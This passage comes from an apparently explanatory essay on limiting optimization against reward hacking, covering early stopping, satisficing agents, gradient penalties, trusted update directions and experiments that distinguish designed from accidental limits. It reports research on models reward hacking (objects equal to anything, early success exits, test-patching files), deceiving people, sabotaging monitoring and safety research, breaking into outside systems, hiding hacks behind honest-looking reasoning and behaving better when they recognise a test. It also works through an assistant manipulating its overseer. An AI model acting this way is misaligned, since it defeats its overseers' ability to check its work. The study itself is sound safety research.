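### Early stopping with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used the geometry of the problem to work out when to stop optimizing. They generated small simulated environments of four kinds, paired random true rewards with imperfect proxies, and increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell. The fall was milder for agents that gave less weight to distant rewards, which is consistent with the protection that short episodes can give.

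Their method treats each reward function as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every action in every state. After removing the parts of the arrows that can't affect which policy is better, they measure the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. A small angle means the two rank policies similarly.

Training moves the agent's behaviour through the same space. At first the behaviour can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what the environment allows and has to move along them, so it turns away from that direction. If the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, the true reward is sure to keep rising while training moves within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy. With θ = 30, training can continue until its direction has turned by 60 degrees, but with θ = 80 it must stop after 10 degrees.

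This rule prevented the fall in every case, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%. Unlike a limit on training steps, it doesn't loosen when a faster algorithm makes more progress per step, because its condition depends on direction.

But the developer has to know θ, and an undiscovered exploit would make the true angle larger than the estimate. Karwowski and colleagues also used environments small enough to calculate everything exactly, which isn't possible for a language model in the real world.

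### Thresholds while a model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that applies thresholds to a language model's answers without retraining the model. SITAlign maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum.

To choose the minimum harmlessness score, the researchers drew 20 answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 was a reasonable minimum. As the model writes, SITAlign considers ten possible next tokens at a time and estimates how the finished answer would score with each one. It then gives harmlessness only about as much weight as is needed to reach the minimum.

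On a set of safety-related prompts, SITAlign improved on an earlier method that maximizes a weighted mixture of rewards by 22.3% when GPT-4 compared their answers for helpfulness. For example, both methods produced refusals to a question about how to dispose of a body, but SITAlign's also suggested consulting a funeral director. The earlier method did better on harmlessness.

A threshold like this reduces optimization of the harmlessness score, which could otherwise make a model refuse too much. SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, subject to a KL penalty. The threshold may also become less reliable under optimization, because the researchers checked it on ordinary answers rather than on answers that a search had selected for just reaching −12. They left open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

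### Agents that aim for a range

A project led by Jobst Heitzig went further and designed agents with no reward to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose goal, or "aspiration", is to bring one or more quantities into a target range. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

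When the goal concerns a single quantity, the agent first uses a model of its environment to calculate the lowest and highest average totals it can still reach after each action. It then picks a candidate action by any criterion. Suppose the target is an average of 10 pieces of fruit and the candidate would lead to an average of 12. The agent then finds a second action that would lead to a lower average, such as 7. Choosing the candidate 60% of the time and the second action 40% of the time gives an average of 10. After seeing the result, the agent sets a new target for the remaining steps so that the average over all possible results still meets the original goal.

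The paper proves that the expected total falls within the range if the range is attainable and the model is correct. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method is no harder in principle than ordinary planning.

A target range usually leaves many acceptable policies, and the agent can choose among them by explicit safety criteria. One criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or malfunctioned. An agent with ten steps left and two actions at each step, all leading to different states, has a disordering potential of 10 bits. With four actions at each step, it has 20 bits. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from people.

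Requiring an agent only to hit an average is a weak constraint. An agent told to restore the average global temperature could toss a coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. Designers can also require low variance, but criteria that sound sensible can still produce odd behaviour.

In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A criterion meant to keep its remaining target moderate made it harvest as fast as possible for two days. A similar criterion, meant to keep each day's harvest moderate, made it wait four days and then rush. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against strictly minimizing any such criterion. They recommend that the agent favour actions that do well on it but still choose with some randomness.

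The project has set aside the question of whether such an agent might get somebody else to maximize on its behalf, so it has not solved the problem of reflective stability. Later papers in the same line also reintroduce a quantity for the agent to increase. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), that quantity is people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have. The agent maximizes it "softly", making better actions more likely without always taking the best one. The measure includes protections, such as extra weight on a person's last bit of power, but it is still a proxy that could be wrong.

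### Do non-maximizers seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that giving up maximization doesn't remove an agent's tendency to gather resources or resist being switched off, though a satisficer might be expected to have less reason than a maximizer to do either. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Values of 10, 5 and 0 points can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

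A maximizer survives under four of the six assignments. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 points always survives under two assignments and survives half the time under the other four. Averaged over all six, both survive two thirds of the time.

Their general result applies when a larger set of options, such as those open to an agent that stays alive, contains n copies of a smaller set. For any goal, among all the ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes, the versions that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller one by at least n to one. This holds for satisficers, for best-of-n and for quantilizers when all options start out equally likely, and for any other rule that depends only on the options' expected scores.

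The result is a count of goals, and it shows less about motives than the word "seek" suggests. An agent that ignored the points and picked one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random would also survive two thirds of the time. Developers also don't choose goals by shuffling points. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove we will build AI systems that seek power over the world, and don't apply to systems whose decisions can't be redirected by changing their goals. But the theorem does show that a milder rule for handling expected scores will not, by itself, remove the tendency across most goals.

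The aspiration project replied that it doesn't recommend satisficers or quantilizers, and that its agents choose plans by explicit safety criteria rather than at random. It also doubted that anyone had proved the claim for every rule based on expected scores, and suspected that the argument assumed a random choice among plans. Both objections seem mistaken, since Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers every such rule and needs no random choice. But the main reply stands, because an agent that also considers disordering potential doesn't decide by expected scores alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Whether such an agent avoids seeking power then depends on how well its safety criteria measure power.

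### A threshold on the overseer's approval

The effect of a capped reward depends heavily on its threshold, as the assistant that recommends suppliers shows. Suppose every recommendation whose approval meets the threshold earns the same reward, and the assistant chooses among the acceptable kinds in the same proportions as human advisers do. The table uses the approval scores and hidden harms from the quantilizer example.

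| Approval needed | Costs set out plainly | Best reason first | Drawback left out | Hint about her superiors | Average hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 80 | 0% | 80% | 16% | 4% | 5.6 |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 28 |
| 95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |

At 70, the assistant behaves exactly like the human advisers. At 80, it does four times as much harm as the advisers, but less than half as much as the 0.1-quantilizer does. At 90, every acceptable recommendation is misleading or manipulative.

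A threshold that suits one decision may not suit the next. If all the suppliers are poor, an honest recommendation might get an approval of only 60, while a hint about the overseer's superiors still gets 85. With a threshold of 80, the assistant then learns to manipulate her on the decisions where she most needs honest advice. The developers could also give full reward for reporting that no supplier is good enough, but unless somebody checks those reports, the assistant could earn it by making one every time.

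## Can an accidental limit be turned into a designed one?

Another way to design a limit is to find an accidental effect that already improves training, work out why it helps, and write that effect into the training objective. Researchers have done this with a side effect of the size of training steps.

### The hidden penalty in large steps

Training usually reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is how steeply the loss changes with each parameter. The algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a short way downhill, and repeats. Because the gradient changes during each step, the parameters drift off the exact downhill path.

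Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out where they go instead. If the step size h is moderate, they closely follow the exact downhill path of a different loss:

original loss + (h/4) × ‖gradient‖².

The last factor is the sum of the squared slopes, so gradient descent behaves as if somebody had penalized steep places, although nobody did. For example, suppose the loss is x²/2, x starts at 1 and the step size h is 0.1. One step takes x to 0.9. In the same time, the exact path would take x to 0.9048 for the original loss and to 0.9003 for the modified loss, so the modified loss gives a closer match to the actual step.

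The penalty matters when many solutions fit the data equally well. Barrett and Dherin study a model with two parameters whose product must match a target. If the target is 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly, but near the second pair the squared gradient is about 50 times larger at the same loss. Larger steps lead training towards flatter solutions like (1, 1), where small changes to the parameters increase the loss less.

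Like an incidental margin, this effect depends on the optimizer being imperfect. Halving the step size halves the penalty, and an optimizer that followed the downhill path exactly would have no penalty at all. Most training also estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) showed that the penalty is then roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, as long as batches are small. A developer who moves from batches of 32 to batches of 512 to use more processors, and keeps the same step size, could weaken the penalty about 16-fold without noticing.

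### Writing the penalty down

Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a strength the developer chooses separately from the step size. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether explicit terms could replace the noise from small batches. They removed that noise by training an image classifier on all 50,000 training images at every step, then added one remedy after another.

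| Training method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Small random batches | 95.70% |
| All images at every step | 75.42% |
| The same, with ten times as many steps | 87.36% |
| Also capping the size of the gradient | 93.85% |
| Also adding the gradient penalty and doubling the step size | 95.68% |

Longer training and the cap closed most of the gap, and the penalty helped close the rest. Simple random noise was a poor substitute, giving 61% or 79% depending on its form. The accidental limit therefore helped through something more specific than noise in general, which a developer would have to identify before designing a replacement. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) addresses how to measure such hidden penalties, using Barrett and Dherin's penalty, whose strength is known, as a test case.

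### Why flat solutions might keep a proxy accurate

These results concern accuracy on new images. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward hacking. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high proxy reward, so a flat solution is a broad plateau and a sharp one is a narrow peak. For example, an automated judge might give a wrong answer top marks because of an odd arrangement of brackets. If the brackets changed slightly, the score would collapse, even though the answer would be just as wrong as before.

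They argue that penalizing the gradient steers training towards plateaus, where small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the proxy reward, and that on a plateau two similar answers from the model seldom get very different proxy scores. If the true reward never differs much between similar answers, any large difference in their proxy scores must be a mistake.

The paper turns the last step into a bound. Suppose that a share P of answer pairs are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, while their true rewards differ by at most D. The reward model's prediction error then exceeds that of a perfect model by at least

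2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P,

where σ is the sigmoid, which here turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess error is at least 0.022 nats. For comparison, a reward model that guessed at random would have a total error of 0.69 nats.

But although the bound implies that a proxy with sharp differences is wrong, it doesn't imply that a proxy without them is right. For example, a judge that overrates every confident answer by the same amount has a flat region in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima. Flatness doesn't guarantee good performance in ordinary training either. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found cases where some of the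 flattest models perform badly on new data.

The theory also assumes continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint, with normally distributed random variation. A language model chooses discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward may not be smooth either.

### Resets and explicit penalties

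The first experiments used an indirect version of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts with a KL penalty, and regularly reset its reference to the current model. The resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to a gold evaluator. In theory, repeated resets have the same effect as a weaker penalty, but no fixed penalty strength did as well. Resets also helped two of the three other models and made little difference to the third.

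After each reset, the gradient grew at first and shrank only once the proxy reward had levelled off. The reward model's error on the trained model's answers shrank with it. Here, training for longer provided the protection, and early stopping would have lost it. Flatness may not fully explain the benefit. The researchers suggest that resets also help by keeping the trained model near a region where the reward model is accurate.

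The explicit version subtracts a penalty, γ × ‖gradient‖², from the objective, where γ sets the penalty's strength. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm takes a tiny trial step along the gradient, recalculates the gradient there and compares the two gradients. This raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Since generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, each round of training took about 1% longer.

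The table compares Qwen2.5 models trained with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with the gradient penalty. The first row gives win rates against reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on GSM8K.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 3 billion parameters | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
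| Mathematics with rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence about reward hacking. The judge was a small language model that was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, the models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the smaller model's run, the gradient grew as the hacking began, which fits the theory.

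The rule-based reward gave points for formatting and correct answers, and without a penalty the smaller model focused too much on formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, the model kept improving on the easiest problems after step 250 but got slightly worse on the hardest. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking, which stretches the term, because the model still earned its reward by solving problems.

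The comparison with the KL penalty is less conclusive. The researchers tuned both penalties for the general instructions but reused cautious settings for mathematics. They also put the KL estimate in the loss, which is common practice, although Shah and colleagues had found that this does not optimize the stated objective. A more carefully tuned and implemented KL penalty might have done better.

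The gradient penalty also looked weaker on the summarization task. In a side experiment with one run per setting, its best result was 58.4%, below the 62.2% for an ordinary KL penalty, although the runs may not be directly comparable. Making γ ten times larger reduced the result to 47.6%.

### Confining updates to trusted directions

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the direction of training instead. They compared the main direction in which a model's parameters had moved by step 20 with its direction by step 80. In a clean run, the similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the direction did not change. In a run with reward hacking, it was about 0.2 lower on average and below 0.1 in some layers.

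The method begins with a short period of supervised training on clean examples. It finds the main directions in which this training changed the parameters, then removes the part of every later reinforcement learning update that lies outside those directions. The number of directions it keeps, called the rank, determines how much freedom the model has to change.

The test used a three-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problems. The table shows the average true reward, measured without the loophole.

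| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The last column makes the method look safer than it is. At the batch size Deng, Huang and colleagues used, two passes take about 190 steps. The models with ranks 5 and 10 avoided hacking only until about step 200, while the rank-1 model had not reached the hacking stage by step 400. The researchers call their paper preliminary and say the method delays hacking.

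Unlike in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the gradient penalty only delayed the collapse. The loophole may have been a plateau, because a shortcut in the prompt can work however the model words the rest of its answer. The penalty may also have needed different settings for this task.

### Are these designed limits?

Both methods pass the first two of the four tests for a designed limit, because the limit is stated as a quantity and a parameter sets it. The gradient penalty also no longer depends on the step size or batch size, so changes to these that would weaken the original accidental limit don't weaken the penalty.

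It still doesn't hold against every better optimizer, because it is zero wherever the gradient is zero, including at the top of the highest peak. Suppose a single parameter controls how often a model uses an exploit that earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. If the exploit's share of answers is p, the slope in the usual formula for such a choice is p(1 − p), so the model maximizes

p − γ × p²(1 − p)².

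With γ = 10, a model that starts with a rare exploit and climbs in small steps gets stuck when p reaches about 6%. But the best possible value is at p = 100%, where the penalty disappears, and an optimizer that could jump past about 40% would climb the rest of the way. Although the penalty is designed, it still protects only because the optimizer can't cross the gap. The KL penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as a rare exploit becomes more common.

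Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, under exact training, a KL penalty limits how much more common exploits can become when the reward is pass-or-fail. For example, if a model starts with a pass rate of 50% and the penalty's weight, β, is 10, exploits can become at most 16 percentage points more common. They give no similar bound for the gradient penalty, which measures how sensitive the reward is to changes in the model, not whether answers are correct. If a verifier accepted every answer, the gradient would be zero, so the penalty would have no effect.

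Neither penalty can guarantee fewer exploits without risking correct answers. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers, only one of which is right. The training record looks the same whichever one is right, so a rule that suppresses the wrong answer in one case would suppress the right answer in the other. Moya and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs more information about correctness, such as human checks of some accepted answers. The clean examples behind the trusted directions provide some of this information.

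Trusted directions do better on the third test in one respect, because a better optimizer can't move the parameters in a forbidden direction if the algorithm applies the restriction exactly. But it can move any distance in the permitted directions, and the results for ranks 5 and 10 suggest that moving in them can still lead to the exploit.

The fourth test is whether anyone checks the limit. A developer could monitor the gradient's size during training, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that this could mislead if the model has settled on a flat exploit. The developer would still need an independent measure of true reward.

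### Who pays for a limit

The developer also needs a reason to keep a limit. Suppose a limit costs the developer $1 million a year in lost sales and prevents $5 million of harm, of which the developer would have to pay for only $500,000. Keeping the limit is better overall, but the developer saves money by dropping it. If the same limit improved the product enough to bring in $2 million, the developer would keep it even if it didn't care about the harm.

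The KL penalty has often been an accidental limit, which helps explain why many developers dropped it. It also failed to help in a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026). They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, using a verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, ordinary training made these answers less common, because they were penalized on the other problems. A strong KL penalty cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

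The gradient penalty looks more like the second case. It improved scores in most of the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues and let them use a smaller judge. Training with the penalty and a judge of 1.5 billion parameters took 84 minutes, while reaching the same accuracy without the penalty took 88 minutes and a judge of 4 billion parameters.

Other researchers have used similar methods only to improve performance. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) limits sharp updates to make training more stable and effective. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) seek flat solutions so that a model keeps a wider variety of correct answers to mathematics problems. They left out the KL penalty because it hinders exploration.

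A developer who adopts a limit to improve performance will also tune it for performance. Kim and colleagues vary the strength of their limit during training and with the difficulty of the problem. They count an answer as correct if the verifier accepts it, and their method keeps common accepted answers from displacing rare ones. If a rare accepted answer is an exploit, the method might preserve it too.

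Ackermann and colleagues likewise chose the penalty strength γ for the general instructions by its win rate. A company that did the same would have no reason to keep that value if a weaker penalty later scored better. The company could set a minimum strength in advance, or a regulator or customer could require one, but someone would have to accept the lower score.

The performance benefit may also shrink as graders improve. In the experiments on general instructions, the gradient penalty had its clearest advantage with weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest one. In mathematics, the penalty added 66 percentage points for the larger model with a weak judge, but only 3 with a rule-based reward. A better grader could still miss a rare but serious exploit. If that exploit appears in one answer in 100,000, removing it changes a benchmark score by at most 0.001 percentage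 points, so a developer who tunes for the score has no reason to strengthen the penalty.

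## Which experiments would tell the two kinds of limit apart?

Good behavior at one optimization setting doesn't show whether a system's limit is designed or accidental. If an assistant manipulates its overseer in 1 of 10,000 recommendations, it may have a cap that holds the rate there, or it may not have trained long enough to do it more often. To find out, an experimenter has to change the optimization and see whether manipulation becomes more common.

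The table lists five ways to do this. The last column assumes that the designed limit works as intended.

| Test | Result with an incidental margin | Result with a designed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pressure and keep the proxy fixed | Exploits become more common, with no stated ceiling | Exploits stay below the stated bound |
| Remove one imperfection at a time | At least one removal makes exploits more common | No removal takes exploits above the bound |
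| Tell the model about exploits | Exploits jump if only a weak search prevented them | Exploits stay within the stated multiple of their new starting rate |
| Compare systems at equal proxy reward | About as many exploits as in an unlimited system with that score | Fewer exploits, if the limit does more than slow training |
| Follow checkpoints through a run | Exploits appear or multiply late in the run | Exploits level off below the bound |

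### Raising the pressure

Increasing optimization pressure tests a designed limit only if the limit stays in place. For a quantilizer, this means keeping q fixed and ranking more samples. For a KL penalty, it means keeping the weight and the reference model fixed and training for ten or a hundred times as many steps. For early stopping, it means keeping the number of steps fixed and running a more efficient algorithm.

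The model's environment and available actions also have to stay the same. Wahi recommends holding them fixed when comparing optimization methods, and reporting any change as part of the experiment. If a coding agent gets internet access at the same time as a longer training run, either change could explain a rise in cheating.

A flat result over a narrow range proves little. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in a million answers, and an experimenter checks 1,000 final answers from best-of-n at each value of n. The chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 1% when n is 10, 10% when n is 100 and 63% when n is 1,000. An experimenter who stopped at 100 would probably find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the system has a limit.

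### Removing imperfections

Few attempts per task, noisy updates and short runs can all keep an exploit rare. Removing these limits one at a time can show which one matters, but it can fail when either of two limits is enough to block the exploit. Suppose an exploit becomes common only if the model makes 64 attempts per task and trains for 5,000 steps. Increasing either alone would change nothing, but increasing both would raise the exploit from 0.01% to 40% of outputs.

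The experiment therefore also needs a run with every imperfection removed. With four imperfections, that makes six runs: an ordinary one, four with a different imperfection removed in each, and one with all four removed. Testing every combination would take 16 runs.

Some imperfections are hard to separate. Larger batches make training updates less noisy, but they also weaken the hidden penalty on steep gradients unless the experimenter raises the step size.

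### Equal scores and successive checkpoints

Comparing systems at equal proxy reward shows whether a limit changes how a model succeeds or only slows it down. Suppose two coding agents each pass 80% of their tests. The first was trained without a penalty and stopped early, and it passes 72% of the tests with honest solutions and 8% with exploits. The second was trained for longer with a penalty. If it passes 79% with honest solutions and 1% with exploits, the penalty has favoured honest work. If it also passes 72% with honest solutions and 8% with exploits, early stopping would have done just as well.

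The comparison needs separate measurements of proxy and true reward on a common scale. A judge that scores every answer five points too high produces a gap between the two before any optimization. Wahi suggests subtracting the starting model's gap, which leaves only the part that optimization added.

Testing successive checkpoints shows when a margin starts to disappear. Suppose the odds of an exploit grow tenfold every 100 steps, and an experimenter checks 1,000 outputs at each checkpoint.

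| Training step | Exploit's share of outputs | Expected number in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 400 | 9% | 91 |
| 500 | 50% | 500 |

The experimenter may not see the exploit until step 300, which is 200 steps before it makes up half of all outputs. If the growth stays steady, two nonzero measurements are enough to project it. Counting exploits can still miss a change in why a model behaves well, such as the growing responsiveness to the grader that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.

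Reward hacking doesn't always increase steadily during training. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking. In several long runs, a model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. A checkpoint saved during the collapse would have shown almost no hacking.

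### Telling the model about exploits

The experiment they were reproducing is the best-known example of helping a model's search. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models knowledge of certain hacks, some through prompts and others through further training on invented documents that described the hacks. They then trained the models in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its real models.

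*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without such help. With help, the models learned to hack, and Rogero recounts that they also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

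Claude rarely hacked without help, and this limit was therefore at least partly accidental. The environments contained exploits and rewarded their use, but the model seldom found them on its own.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. They used competitive programming problems with three weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test results to passes. The prompt for one group of models described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. Another group trained on about 70,000 invented documents.

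Both Olmo models learned to hack after training on the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Even with this training, the researchers had to encourage exploration by using more attempts per task and loosening the clipping rule. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

A separate 2026 study by Yudelson and Ivanov, which used reinforcement learning alone, also included the larger GPT-OSS model (120 billion parameters). That model's results varied with the set-up.

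| What GPT-OSS 120B learned about the hacks beforehand | Did it learn to hack? |
|---|---|
| Invented documents only | No |
| A description in the prompt, with a request not to use them | Yes, but not in every run |
| Documents and a description in the prompt | Yes |
| Nothing, but with more varied environments and a curriculum that encouraged exploration | Yes |

The first row alone might suggest that GPT-OSS 120B was resistant to reward hacking, but the last row shows that it could find hacks without being told about them. The environments and training settings also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the help. It does show that one negative result is weak evidence of resistance. The same caution applies to EleutherAI's difficulty in getting Qwen 3 models to hack.

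### Not finding an exploit and not using it

A model may leave an exploit alone because it doesn't find it or because it isn't inclined to use it. In the simplest case,

exploit rate = chance of finding the exploit × chance of using it once found.

Suppose models A and B each use an exploit in 0.1% of attempts. A finds the exploit in only 0.1% of attempts but uses it whenever it finds it. B always notices the exploit but uses it only 0.1% of the time. If an experimenter describes the exploit to both, A's rate rises to 100% and B's stays at 0.1%.

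Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models sometimes resembled A. In one maze task, a model could exploit its reward by searching the files for the one that calculated it. The model rarely searched, but when it did, it exploited the reward successfully. In other unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped.

The models that Golechha and colleagues trained on documents started out more like B. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned the three hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models that hadn't seen the documents. But they almost never used the hacks in coding tasks unless the prompt encouraged it. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that can recall a hack when asked about hacking may not recall it while writing a program.

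Reinforcement learning then made the Olmo models hack frequently, so their initial tendency not to hack was not a lasting limit. The researchers had chosen problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. On such problems, even rare hacks can make up a large share of the successes that training reinforces.

Partway through one training run, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that strictly forbade reward hacking. The hacking rate fell at first but soon climbed back. A helped-search test should therefore measure a model twice, once when it learns about the exploit and again after further training with that knowledge.

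The help can itself change the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training on the documents alone did not increase misaligned behaviour, but in the open reproduction it increased it in two of the four models. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same environments with the hacks disabled, which helps separate the effect of hacking from that of the rest of the training.

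The studies disagree about whether hacking leads to wider misalignment. Anthropic's models became misaligned on all of the company's tests, while the open reproduction found inconsistent effects. After training on the documents, one Olmo model with 7 billion parameters was willing to frame a colleague in 65% of tests, but its rates were below 6% on the other misalignment tests. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond reward hacking. So losing the margin against one exploit may have few further effects in one system and many in another.

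### What 10,000 clean samples prove

Finding no exploits in a sample sets an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent samples contain none is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

For 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.03%. That may be low enough for the current model, but later training can multiply the rate.

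| Samples with no exploits | Upper bound now | After 10-fold amplification | After 1,000-fold amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | No useful bound |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If training multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1,000 rather than its probability, the 30% becomes 23%. An increase this large is plausible, since two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained went from almost never cheating to nearly always cheating.

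The calculation assumes independent samples. Suppose the 10,000 samples are 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the exploit works on only some prompts. On those prompts the model uses it often, so 100 answers would reveal it. The samples then amount to only 100 independent cases, so up to 3% of prompts could still trigger the exploit.

It also assumes that the experimenter would recognize every exploit. If a detector catches only half of them, 10,000 clean samples count as only 5,000, and the bound doubles to 0.06%. Real searches can also miss part of the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude models might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents where a model broke into a real outside system. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved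 internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is much stronger evidence, but it still depends on the filter and on Claude's judgment.

### Misleading measurements

Errors in the gold evaluator can make either kind of limit look better than it is. If the model learns to exploit these errors, true reward seems to keep rising with optimization pressure, and the experimenter may conclude that a limit is working. The invented usage policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly are an example. Using several evaluators with different weaknesses helps, as does having people examine the highest-scoring outputs.

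Evaluators can also exaggerate a problem. Golechha and colleagues found that their original automated judges sometimes labelled gibberish, confusion or philosophical discussion as misaligned, so they replaced these judges with a stricter one. They also dropped a test on which a model could misbehave only after decoding a simple cipher, because most open models scored 0% for misalignment. Most of these models couldn't decode the cipher, so their scores weren't a result of good behaviour.

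A limit can also make exploits harder to detect without making them rarer. In the same study, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with different KL penalties hacked at similar rates, but the model with the stronger penalty more often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then hacked. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have counted fewer hacks and wrongly concluded that the penalty prevented them. The comparison rests on very few runs, but it is a good reason to check a model's actions as well as its written reasoning.

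A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. When researchers told one hacking model that they were evaluating it, its misalignment score fell more than when they told it to act ethically. The samples were small, and the researchers were not confident in the effect. If it is real, all five tests could give reassuring results for a system that has neither kind of limit.

If the boundaries are vague, reviewers may also disagree about which outputs are exploits. If two reviewers disagree about 10% of recommendations, an increase in manipulation from 3% to 5% could depend on who labels them. Reviewers may become used to persuasive language during a long study, which would favour whichever systems they reviewed later. Mixing outputs from all the systems in random order, without telling reviewers where each came from, prevents this.

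Small models are a poor substitute for large ones in experiments that test what a model is too weak to do. If a small model finds an exploit, a larger one probably can too, but a small model's failure to find one is much weaker evidence about the larger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the limitations of its case that misalignment risk is low. A mathematical cap such as the quantilizer's doesn't depend on the size of the model, so experiments on small models are more useful for checking that a developer has implemented such a cap correctly.

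### A study of the assistant and its overseer

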